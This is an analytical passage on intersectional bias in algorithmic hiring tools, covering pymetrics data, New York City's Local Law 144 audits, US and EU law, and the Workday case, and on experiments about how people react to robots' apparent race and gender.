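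People usually make the final decision, but they may not correct the model's bias. In another University of Washington study, 528 people chose among white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates, with or without simulated AI recommendations. Their choices showed little bias without recommendations, but when the recommendations were biased, their choices were biased in the same way. All the candidates were men, so the experiment can't show whether people would also copy a bias against a particular combination of race and gender.

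## Records from deployed hiring systems and audits required by law

Researchers need records from employers or software vendors to see what happened to real applicants, which tests with invented résumés can't show. Employers and vendors rarely share these records, but one vendor, pymetrics, gave outside researchers four years of them. New York City requires some employers to publish bias audits that include figures for sex and race combined.

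### The pymetrics records

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Under its agreement with the researchers, pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information but could not block their findings.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who played enough like the staff. On average, the models recommended 58% of the applicants for a position. The researchers count the rest as rejected because employers with thousands of applications rarely look at people the software doesn't recommend. The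 researchers had no records of whom the employers hired.

Across all positions combined, the software recommended 53.3% of Asian applicants, 52.5% of Black applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, so the software passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers from pymetrics had already reached the same conclusion from pooled figures.

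But US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues tested the positions one by one. They counted adverse impact only if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was still statistically significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) had adverse impact, and these positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. If the software had recommended both groups for these jobs at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

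Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, explains how pooled figures can hide racial disparities within individual jobs. Suppose a tool selects 60% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for finance jobs. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two kinds of job, both groups have an overall selection rate of 50%.

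The arithmetic is the same as for the invented Company C, with job in place of sex. But the 10.6% figure is not an intersectional result, because the masking comes from pooling jobs rather than identities. An auditor could find all 82 positions without knowing any applicant's gender.

### Race and gender together in the pymetrics records

Bommasani and colleagues also published results for race and gender combined. In this table, the impact ratio is each group's overall selection rate divided by white men's, and the last two columns come from the tests of individual positions:

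| Group | Selection rate | Impact ratio, all jobs pooled | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| White women | 58.2% | 1.00 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Hispanic men | 56.8% | 0.97 | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| Hispanic women | 56.7% | 0.97 | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| Asian men | 54.1% | 0.93 | 5.2% | 19.5% |
| Asian women | 51.9% | 0.89 | 6.7% | 19.6% |
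| Black men | 52.0% | 0.89 | 9.7% | 35.4% |
| Black women | 53.0% | 0.91 | 8.5% | 43.8% |

An auditor who compared only women with men would have found adverse impact on women in under 2% of positions, and those positions received 0.6% of women's applications. Yet 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. An auditor who compared racial groups would have found much of this impact, and the researchers conclude that the disparities are similar to those for race alone, regardless of the applicant's gender.

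The overall selection rates support them for Black women, whose rate was 1.0 point higher than Black men's, while white women's rate was 0.1 points lower than white men's. The interaction is therefore 1.1 points in Black women's favor. For Asian women, it is 2.1 points against them. Each of the four groups in that comparison submitted more than 200,000 applications, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But these rates are again pooled, and Asian women may have applied more often for jobs where the software recommended fewer people. Someone with the records could check this by calculating the interaction within each position.

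The 44% figure needs careful interpretation, partly because dividing people into smaller groups tends to lower impact ratios, which compare each group with the most-selected one. Suppose a model selects 50% of Black women, 50% of Black men, 57% of white men and 63% of white women, with equal numbers in each group. By race, the ratio is 50/60, or 0.83, which passes. By race and gender, it is 50/63, or 0.79, which fails, even though the model selects Black women and Black men at the same rate. This effect probably explains part of the rise from 26% for all Black applicants to 35% for Black men and 44% for Black women.

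The 8.5% figure may be too low because most of the positions tested received too few applications from Black women to reveal anything but a large gap. The 56 positions with adverse impact on Black women received about 530 applications from Black women each, while the other 604 received about 63 each.

These results also don't establish illegal discrimination, because the researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job and couldn't tell whether a fairer model would have served the employer equally well. Many applicants lived outside the United States, so the US four-fifths rule doesn't apply to them. Other vendors score résumés or videos instead of games, so their results could be quite different.

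### Rejection by many employers at once

When many employers use the same vendor, a person may face much the same test at each. Pymetrics stored applicants' game results and reused them for up to 330 days, and 42 of its models screened applicants for more than one company. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. Both rates are higher than they would be if the decisions were independent. In Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment with fictitious applicants to large US companies, by contrast, rejections were roughly independent.

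Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 20 people. The researchers also simulated a sample of applicants applying more widely. Applicants needed 25 applications to reduce their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The published rates combine all races and genders, so they don't show whether Black women or Asian women were more likely to be rejected everywhere.

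### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain hiring and promotion software without a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 5, 2023.

The auditor calculates impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. The categories come from a federal reporting form with two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups, so the combined table has 14 subgroups. The law is one of the few that require auditors to report results for Black women as a group.

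For pymetrics' pooled data, the entry for Black women would be 53.0/58.3, or 0.91, which looks reassuring. The city allows auditors to pool records across jobs and even employers. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to test each position separately instead. An auditor can follow the city's rules, report every combination of race and sex, and still miss adverse impact because the records are pooled.

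For software that scores candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone in the data. Employers often use a different cutoff. If an employer interviews only the top tenth, half of Black women could score above the median while almost none get an interview, and the required table would show no problem.

Auditors may also leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This affects the combined table most. If Native American applicants are 3% of all applicants and half of them are women, they appear in the table for race, but both the men and the women can be missing from the table for race and sex. The exclusion avoids flagging disparities based on only a few people, but it also removes the groups that auditors already know least about.

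### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching, because the city keeps no public collection, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits.

All the low ratios came from the tables for race or for race and sex combined, so an audit limited to sex would have missed them. But Gerchick and colleagues give a single figure for the race and combined tables together, which doesn't show how often a combined table revealed a gap that the race table had hidden. They have released their data, so other researchers could separate the two kinds of table and test the gaps for statistical significance.

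Some audits provide little evidence of how the software treats real applicants. An auditor may use "test data" if there aren't enough real records, and 16% of the reports did. One auditor generated the scores with a random number function, so any differences between groups were due to chance. Another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Several employers, including JetBlue, Pfizer and Burlington, appear to have published some identical results for software from the vendor HireVue, so a reader can't tell how much of the data came from each employer.

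One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect. The law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 for Black women and keep using the software, although someone could still sue under other laws.

### Compliance and enforcement

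Employers largely decide for themselves whether New York City's AI hiring law applies to them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers software only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule people's conclusions. An employer can therefore argue that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters give the software's score no more weight than the résumé.

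In an early search, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) found only 13 different audit reports. The title refers to the fact that outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law or has decided that its software isn't covered. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications, according to an industry report. The law doesn't cover all such software, so the gap overstates any violations, but it is hard to believe that only 2% of these companies use covered tools.

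The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the city department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote.

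Enforcement may become stricter. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and an interest in algorithmic decisions. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but those audits would still pool jobs and use the median unless the city changed its rules.

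### Combined claims in US courts

After *DeGraffenreid*, US courts became more willing to hear claims of discrimination based on combined traits. In *Lam v. University of Hawai'i* (1994), a woman of Vietnamese descent alleged that a law school had passed her over for a director post because of her race and sex. The trial court had treated the school's favorable view of an Asian man and a white woman as evidence against her claim. The Ninth Circuit reversed because Asian women face stereotypes that neither Asian men nor white women share, and so it accepted the constitutive claim about Asian women.

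In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), however, a federal court in Washington, D.C., allowed a plaintiff to combine sex with only one other characteristic, fearing that claims would otherwise multiply without end. Kong raised a similar problem about where an auditor should stop. In 2020, the Tenth Circuit let women over 40 who had lost their jobs at a casino sue under Title VII for discrimination against older women, even though a separate statute covers age discrimination.

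Most US antidiscrimination statutes still don't mention combinations of protected characteristics. In 2024, California passed Senate Bill 1137, which amended the state's main civil rights laws to cover discrimination based on any such combination. The legislature also endorsed the *Lam* decision, and the law took effect in January 2025. Plaintiffs there no longer have to persuade a judge that such a claim exists, but they still have to prove it. Those who rely on statistics about a small group face the same difficulty as the plaintiff in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*.

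### The argument over disparate impact

A practice has a *disparate impact* if it disadvantages a protected group, even if no one intended to discriminate. This matters for software because it is hard to show that anyone meant a model to reject Black women. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact claims in 1971, and Congress wrote them into Title VII in 1991. Once plaintiffs show the disparity, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Plaintiffs can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

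In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to end federal agencies' use of disparate impact as far as the law allows. The order argues that people with equal opportunities may still have different outcomes, and that employers who fear lawsuits over those differences will hire by race to balance their numbers. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a June 2026 federal memo went further, arguing that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has also deleted its guidance on AI's adverse impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

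Intersectional audits strengthen the concern raised in the order. In a small applicant pool divided into 14 subgroups, at least one subgroup is likely to fall below 0.8 by chance. An employer who treated the four-fifths rule as a strict requirement for every subgroup would be under pressure to use the quickest fix, setting a different cutoff for each group, which Title VII has forbidden since 1991.

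Defenders of disparate impact reply that a disparity only starts the inquiry. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. An employer can keep a test that does, whatever its impact ratios. This reply is strong if employers respond to disparities by checking whether their tests predict job performance, but weaker if they quietly adjust the numbers to avoid a lawsuit. Requiring gaps to be statistically significant, as Bommasani and colleagues do, would also remove many of the failures that occur by chance.

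The executive order doesn't repeal the statute, so private plaintiffs can still sue. But few rejected applicants have the money for a statistician or know how the software treated anyone else. An agency that can demand a vendor's records can much more easily discover that a tool works badly for Asian women in particular.

### The Workday case

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and got no offers, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). He sued Workday in federal court in California in 2023. In July 2024, the court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate-impact claims, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

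Mobley's complaint concerns race, age and disability, which are covered by separate federal statutes. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* lists Title VII for race, the Americans with Disabilities Act for disability, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act for age. In May 2025, the court let Mobley notify other older applicants so they could join the age claim. That group includes white applicants, women and people without disabilities.

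Separate comparisons by age and race suit older applicants well if Workday's software disadvantages all of them. But if it mainly disadvantages older Black men, the age comparison averages them with everyone else over 40, and the race comparison averages them with younger Black applicants and Black women, so either could make the gap look small. Nobody has published evidence that the software behaves this way, and the court hasn't decided whether it discriminates.

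Workday argued in January 2026 that the age statute doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, as HR Dive reported. The judge disagreed and in July refused to let the company appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she also refused to dismiss claims under California law. California's employment discrimination statute covers race, age and disability together, so a combined claim fits more naturally there than under three separate federal laws.

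### European rules

The European Union's highest court took a position much like the *DeGraffenreid* judge's in *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin* (2016). David Parris, a gay lecturer, wanted his partner to receive a survivor's pension. The pension plan required couples to have married or entered a civil partnership before the member turned 60, but Ireland didn't recognize same-sex partnerships until after Parris had turned 60. The court found no unlawful discrimination by sexual orientation or age, and held that the two combined could not establish discrimination if neither did alone. But the rule shut out gay men of his generation, while younger gay employees could still form a partnership in time and older straight employees had been free to marry.

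The EU's 2023 directive on pay transparency recognizes intersectional discrimination, which it defines as discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground, such as ethnic origin or disability. The directive applies to pay, not to hiring software generally, and its definition doesn't cover combinations that leave out sex, such as age and ethnicity.

The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Providers of such software will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but the Act does not prescribe a table of subgroups as New York does. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

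### Missing identity data

In the pymetrics records, race is missing for 60% of applicants and gender for 52%. Some applicants declined to answer, but many may never have seen the question, because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask it. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 people gave their race, so they expect that they have undercounted adverse impact. They are probably right about the number of affected applicants, but the direction of any error in the selection rates is less certain, because people who give their race may differ from those who don't.

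Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much missing data could affect the results of audits in New York, 83% of which lacked race or sex for some applicants. If software selects 50 of 100 Black women, and the group selected most often has a rate of 60%, the impact ratio for Black women is 50%/60%, or 0.83. Suppose there are also 40 applicants of unknown race and sex, and all of them are Black women. If the software rejected them all, the selection rate for Black women would be 50/140 and the ratio 0.60. If it selected them all, the rate would be 90/140 and the ratio 1.07.

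By this calculation, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. But the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed they had the same mix of identities as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. Small groups have the widest ranges. For Native Hawaiian and Native American applicants, even a little missing data could mean the ratio was almost anything.

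Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing the selection rate for applicants of unknown identity, which doesn't reduce anyone's privacy. Suppose the software in the example selected 24 of these 40 applicants. The lowest possible rate for Black women is 50/116, if only the 16 rejected applicants were Black women, and the highest is 74/124, if only the 24 selected applicants were. The range for the impact ratio narrows from 0.60–1.07 to 0.72–0.99, which still doesn't settle whether the software passes.

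### Privacy and the collection of identity data

Applicants have good reasons not to disclose their race or disability to a company that is deciding whether to hire them. Employers have less admirable reasons not to ask, since a record of disparities can help someone sue them. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from collecting or sharing such data. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the EU does for the largest online platforms.

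Intersectional audits make the privacy problem worse because they need several facts about the same person. If a published table shows that one Native Hawaiian woman applied and the software rejected her, her colleagues may be able to identify her. Suppressing small entries protects her, but nobody outside the company can then see how the software treats people like her. A sensible compromise is to let an independent body hold the full records and publish results only for larger groups. It could combine several years of data until a small group is big enough to report.

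European data protection law treats ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation as especially sensitive, but not sex or age. A European auditor can therefore compare women with men fairly easily but may struggle to study women of Turkish descent. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data when they need it to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. The pay transparency directive recognizes intersectional discrimination but doesn't require employers to collect data on any protected ground except sex, so the records needed to detect it may not exist.

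Some auditors guess people's race from their surnames and addresses. This tends to misclassify Black people who have common English surnames and live in mostly white neighborhoods. These people may also be richer than average, so the guesses can distort any comparison that involves class. Bommasani and colleagues didn't have names and didn't guess anyone's race.

### Why class is almost never in the records

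The pymetrics records include gender, race and country, but not whether an applicant grew up rich or poor. New York's audits don't cover class either. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying helped keep disability, pregnancy and age out of Local Law 144, even though other laws already protect them. Title VII doesn't prohibit class discrimination, so employers have even less reason to measure class.

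Some places do prohibit class discrimination. Quebec forbids discrimination based on "social condition", and France added economic vulnerability to its list of protected characteristics in 2016. But class is also harder to record than sex. It may mean income, wealth, education, occupation or family background, and a student from a wealthy family may have no income. Job applications contain hints of class, such as a postal code, a school or a gap in employment, but these also reflect race and age.

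Without this information, an auditor can't tell whether software disadvantages Black women as such or poorer applicants of every race, among whom Black women are overrepresented. The two problems could need different remedies. If a game measures reaction time and runs slowly on cheap phones, for instance, letting people play on a library computer might help more than retraining the model.

Employers could ask a voluntary question about family background. Britain's Social Mobility Commission recommends asking what job the main earner in the household had when the applicant was about 14. Many people would probably skip it, as they skip questions about race. Even if everyone answered, the samples would be small. Sorting the answers into three classes would turn New York's 14 subgroups into 42. The positions that Bommasani and colleagues tested for Black women received about 100 applications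 from Black women on average, which would leave roughly 34 in each class.

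## How people respond to a robot's apparent race and gender

Researchers test how people react to robots by changing a robot's color, face or name and keeping the rest the same, much as a correspondence audit changes the name on a résumé and compares employers' replies. Most studies change one cue at a time, so they show something about reactions to dark robots and to female-looking robots, but very little about reactions to robots that people perceive as Black women.

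### The shooter task

The best-known experiment uses a computer task that the psychologist Joshua Correll and colleagues published in 2002, after New York police killed Amadou Diallo, a Black man who was reaching for his wallet. Participants play a police officer. A man appears on the screen for less than a second, holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone, and they press one key to shoot or another to hold fire. Americans tend to be quicker to shoot an armed Black man than an armed white man, and quicker to hold fire on an unarmed white man than on an unarmed Black man. Psychologists call this *shooter bias*.

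In *Robots and racism*, Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues (2018) showed American participants pictures of people and of Nao, a humanoid robot recolored in light and dark human skin tones. Participants showed the same bias toward the robots as toward the people. The researchers also asked what race the robots were, and only 11% of participants answered "does not apply", Bartneck told Ackerman (2018) in *Humans Show Racial Bias Towards Robots of Different Colors*.

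Critics suspected that the experiment itself had prompted people to think about race, because participants had rated Black and white Americans before the task and the task mixed robots with people. In *Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias?*, Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard (2018) ran a 198-person pilot without such prompts. They found no significant differences by skin color in which emotions people saw in a robot or how intense the emotions seemed. But reading a robot's emotions is a different task from deciding in under a second whether to shoot it, so this result doesn't show that the prompts caused the shooter bias.

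Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2019), in *Robots Can Be More Than Black And White*, tested the critics' explanation more directly. They removed the pictures of people and asked about race only after the task. The bias persisted among 106 participants, but in a narrower form. These are the average reaction times, in milliseconds:

| | Dark robot | Light robot |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a gun | 581 | 581 |
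| Holding a harmless object | 633 | 626 |

Participants took about 1% longer to decide not to shoot an unarmed dark robot than an unarmed light one. They were no quicker to shoot an armed dark robot than an armed light one, and they made no more mistakes with dark robots. The delay is unlikely to be due to chance, so it is decent evidence that people associate dark robots with danger, but much weaker evidence that anyone would treat a dark robot noticeably worse.

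### Did a brown robot remove the bias?

The same researchers then added a brown robot. They analyzed the responses of 312 new participants, each of whom saw only one of three models (Nao, InMoov or Robosapien). The overall bias was no longer significant (p = 0.073), and Addison and colleagues concluded that it had disappeared.

In the podcast episode *Robots and Racism*, Bartneck (2019) asked his co-author, the social psychologist Kumar Yogeeswaran, to explain the result. Yogeeswaran suggested that people may have compared the dark robot with the brown one as well as the light one, that "brown" may have evoked several groups with conflicting stereotypes, or that variety may have made group membership seem less relevant.

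All of these explanations are possible, but the two results may not really differ. The researchers found a significant bias in one experiment and not in the other, but they didn't test whether the difference between the experiments was itself significant. The later experiment also measured each person less precisely, with 10 trials for each combination of color and object instead of 32. Some bias also remained in that experiment, where people who saw Robosapien took 9 milliseconds longer to spare the dark version than the light one, a difference that was still significant after a Bonferroni correction.

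Participants were also less likely to call the dark robot Black in the three-color experiment (28%) than in the two-color experiment (47%), and another 22% in the three-color experiment called it Latino. Adding the brown robot may therefore have changed which race people saw in the dark robot, without making them less wary of robots they saw as Black. When other researchers added Latino and Asian men to the original task, the bias against Black men remained. A better test would randomly assign people to see two or three colors and compare the groups.

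None of these experiments varied gender. All of Correll's figures were men, and the task probably draws on a stereotype of Black men as dangerous. Nao has no obvious gender, and the researchers took its skin tones from a photograph of women. If they had given the same robot a man's body in some pictures and a woman's in others, they could have tested whether the bias applies to Black people in general or Black men in particular.

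### Race or just color?

People can react to a color without thinking of race. In *Are Black Robots Like Black People?*, Louine, May and colleagues (2018) showed 504 adults pictures of black, yellow and neutral-colored robots. Participants judged the black robots stronger than the yellow ones and said they would be more likely to move away from the black ones. They rated the yellow robots the friendliest. These reactions may reflect stereotypes about Black people, but dark objects of many kinds look tough and heavy, and yellow is a cheerful color.

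The psychologist Friederike Eyssel avoided this problem by showing all participants the same picture. As she told Bartneck, some German participants learned that the robot had a German name and was built in Germany, while others learned that it had a Turkish name and was built in Istanbul. Participants rated the "German" robot higher, even for its design. Color can't explain the difference in ratings, but the place of manufacture might. Someone who trusts German engineering more than Turkish engineering would give the same ratings without attributing a Turkish identity to the robot.

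Eyssel's team also showed white Americans a lighter and a darker robot. On average, participants thought the two equally capable of planning and feeling. But participants who scored high on a measure of prejudice against Black Americans rated the darker robot differently from those who scored low. The overall average hid this difference, much as an average across subgroups can hide a disparity in an audit.

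### Comments on Bina48, Nadine and Yangyang

*Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities* (Strait, Sánchez Ramos and colleagues, 2018) examines what people wrote about three very lifelike robots that look like women. Bina48 looks Black, Nadine looks white and Yangyang looks Asian.

The researchers collected 535 YouTube comments, from one video of each robot. They discarded comments that were irrelevant, unintelligible, repeated or not in English, and merged consecutive comments by the same person, which left 328. Six assistants who didn't know the hypothesis then classified them. They counted a comment as dehumanizing if it treated the robot as a sexual object, used a racial stereotype, or was hostile or violent. For comparison, they did the same with comments on videos of three famous women:

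| Robot | Comments classified | Dehumanizing | Woman | Dehumanizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bina48 (Black) | 90 | 42% | Beyoncé Knowles | 11% |
| Nadine (white) | 162 | 18% | Cameron Diaz | 13% |
| Yangyang (Asian) | 76 | 36% | Liu Wen | 17% |

Commenters dehumanized Bina48 and Yangyang about twice as often as Nadine. Comments about Bina48 were also more negative in tone than those about Nadine, but comments about Yangyang were not. Some remarks about Yangyang were both enthusiastic and degrading.

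This is evidence about race among female-looking robots, but with only one robot and one video for each race, other explanations remain. The videos ran from just over one minute to almost four, and the robots differ in much more than race. Bina48's movements or conversation could have unsettled viewers and produced the same numbers. The comparison with famous women doesn't help much, since many people who watch a video of Beyoncé are fans.

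The gap is also harder to interpret because the definition of dehumanizing covers sexual, racist and violent comments. If commenters made sexual remarks about all three robots equally often but made racist jokes only about Bina48 and Yangyang, the totals would show more dehumanization of those two. Separate figures for each type of comment would show whether this happened.

The content of the comments is more useful for the constitutive claim, that some harms differ in kind from racism and sexism taken separately. Megan Strait told Bartneck that commenters sexualized Yangyang differently from the other two robots, in a way that resembled how people sexualize Asian women. If she is right, commenters applied to a machine a stereotype of Asian women that isn't applied to white women or Asian men. She didn't say how many comments fit this pattern, so we don't know how common it was.

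### Why female robots alone can't reveal an interaction

Strait also said in the podcast that a robot's race "compounds on the gendering". Her data can't show that. In this case, an interaction would mean that the gap between Black-looking and white-looking robots is larger for female robots than for male ones. Strait and colleagues measured the gap for female robots, which is 24 percentage points, but had no male robots to compare it with. Here is how the result would change with three sets of invented figures for male robots:

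| | White-looking | Black-looking | Gap | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female robots (measured) | 18% | 42% | 24 points | |
| Male robots, case 1 | 5% | 29% | 24 points | 0 |
| Male robots, case 2 | 5% | 10% | 5 points | +19 points |
| Male robots, case 3 | 5% | 45% | 40 points | −16 points |

The measured figures are the same in all three cases. In case 1, commenters are both sexist and racist, and the two effects simply add together. In case 2, they single out the robot that looks like a Black woman. In case 3, looking Black makes more difference for a male robot than for a female one.

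The researchers had good reason to leave out male robots. Bina48 was the only Black-looking android they knew of, and comparing it with a white-looking male robot would have made it impossible to separate the effects of race and gender. In a 2017 study of 24 robots, Strait's team had already found that 40% or more of comments on female-looking androids were abusive. They therefore had evidence about gender, and about race among female robots, but none about Black-looking male robots.

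### Choosing a robot for a job

In *From Human Bias to Robot Choice*, He, Zhang and Barfield (2026) asked 1,038 Americans to choose robots for four workplaces. The sample had roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and white people. For each job, participants chose among six robots that differed only in color. The researchers based four colors on photographs of faces and added silver and teal, which don't resemble skin. They didn't vary the robots' gender.

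In the first experiment, 421 participants saw the workplaces without any people in them. These are their choices:

| | Hospital | Home tutoring | Construction | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 27.9% | 23.5% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| Medium | 15.0% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| Brown | 7.6% | 5.5% | 11.9% | 15.2% |
| Dark | 4.3% | 6.7% | 19.0% | 20.0% |
| Silver | 21.5% | 24.5% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Teal | 23.6% | 30.6% | 29.5% | 24.2% |

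People chose silver or teal robots about half the time. When they chose a robot with a human skin tone, they preferred light robots for the hospital and tutoring, and dark ones for construction and sports.

People seem to have divided these jobs between light and dark robots, without a separate color for each racial or ethnic group. Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* linked the choices to stereotypes about four groups, including Latinos as manual workers and Asians as good at academic subjects. But the table shows that people chose brown, which the researchers matched to Latinos, much less often than dark for construction. They also chose medium, which the researchers matched to Asians, far less often than light for tutoring.

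White participants chose the light robot in the hospital least often, 17% of the time, compared with 21% for Black, 36% for Latino and 38% for Asian participants, so they also did not drive the preference for it. These figures are imprecise because each group had only about 105 people, but the gap between white and Asian participants is too large to attribute to chance.

People may also prefer a light-colored robot for a hospital simply because it looks clean. In a companion paper, *Why That Robot?* (2026), He and colleagues sorted the 4,146 reasons that participants gave in both experiments. Just over half were practical, such as that a white robot looks cleaner or that a brown one hides dirt. Only 1.2% referred to anybody's social identity. The researchers suspect that practical reasons often hide a bias that people don't notice in themselves. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that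 they inferred it from the pattern of choices and didn't measure it. Participants who said that construction sites are dirty may have been giving their real reason.

Adding pale blue and navy robots would help show whether people were responding to race or to how light or dark the robot was. If people chose navy for construction and pale blue for hospitals as strongly as they chose dark and light skin tones, shade rather than race would explain most of the pattern. Silver and teal can't be used for this test because they don't form a light and dark pair.

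Some of the written reasons suggest that participants saw the colors as skin. The share who wrote that a robot should be neutral or shouldn't have a race rose from 2.5% for the least human-like design to 10.6% for the most human-like. People would be unlikely to make this objection to a color they saw only as paint.

He and colleagues also compared people who had picked a robot close to their own skin color. White and Asian participants often said that such a robot seemed calm or friendly, while Black participants gave practical reasons for 75% of their choices of dark robots. The researchers suggest that American culture has removed dark skin's associations with warmth. But people mostly chose dark robots for construction and sports, where practical reasons were common whatever the robot's color. A fair comparison would look at people's reasons for choosing different colors for the same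 job.

### What pictures of workers changed

In the second experiment, 617 other people saw the same workplaces with a human worker in the picture. Each participant saw two workers who fit a stereotype, such as a Latino construction worker or an Asian tutor, and two who did not, such as a white construction worker. He and colleagues counted a choice as a match if the robot's color corresponded to the worker's race. Participants chose a matching robot 19.2% of the time after seeing a worker who fit a stereotype and 6.9% after seeing one who did not.

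Scientific American reported that these participants were nearly six times more likely to make a matching choice than those in the first experiment. But the figure comes from an odds ratio of 5.93, which compares the two kinds of picture within the second experiment, not the two experiments. An odds ratio also isn't a ratio of rates, which here is 2.8 (19.2% divided by 6.9%).

Even 2.8 greatly overstates the effect of the pictures, because people already preferred some of the "matching" colors. A participant who sees a white hospital worker and picks the light robot counts as matching, but 27.9% of people chose that robot without seeing any worker. For a Latino hospital worker, the matching robot is brown, which only 7.6% chose without seeing a worker. Averaged over the four jobs, people in the first experiment, who saw no workers, would have "matched" 17.3% of the time for stereotypical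 workers and 7.8% for the others.

| | No worker shown | Worker shown |
|---|---|---|
| Color matching a stereotypical worker | 17.3% | 19.2% |
| Color matching a less typical worker | 7.8% | 6.9% |

The pictures therefore seem to have raised matching choices by about 2 percentage points for stereotypical workers and lowered them by about 1 point for less typical workers. The two papers list some of the less typical workers differently, but the other list gives a similar starting figure of 6.7%. As a share of skin-toned choices, matching choices for stereotypical workers rose more, from about 35% to roughly 41%, because fewer people chose any skin tone in the second experiment.

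The pictures probably had some effect. In all four jobs, participants chose the stereotypical color more often after seeing the stereotypical worker than after seeing the less typical one. This comparison is fair because it keeps the job and the robot's color the same. But it supports only a modest shift in people's choices, far smaller than sixfold.

### Researchers who found little or nothing

*A Kind Apart* (Banks and Koban, 2022) varied both the skin tone and the gender traits of a humanoid robot. According to Scientific American, these traits had "scant influence" on how people stereotyped it. Participants seemed to treat the robot as a nonhuman agent, a separate category with its own stereotypes. Because the study varied both traits, its result bears more directly on combined effects than the others do. It is evidence against a large combined effect in this setting, but the study could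 easily have missed a small one.

The anthropologist Lionel Obadia, who watches people interact with robots in Europe and Asia, told the magazine that race has not come up as a significant factor in his fieldwork. He doubts that findings based on online pictures will hold for physical robots, and thinks researchers have applied American ideas about race too widely.

Obadia is right about the pictures, because color may be the only thing that distinguishes one robot from another in a still image. In the experiments by He and colleagues, participants could choose only between colors. A robot that walks, talks and makes mistakes gives people much more to judge. Most of the effects in the shooter and job-choice studies may therefore be stronger than any that would occur in a real hospital.

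He is also right that the samples are narrow. The shooter and job-choice experiments used only Americans, and 84 of the 106 people in the two-color shooter experiment were white. Eyssel's German study suggests that people elsewhere may also favor robots from their own group, but it varied the robot's nationality, not its color.

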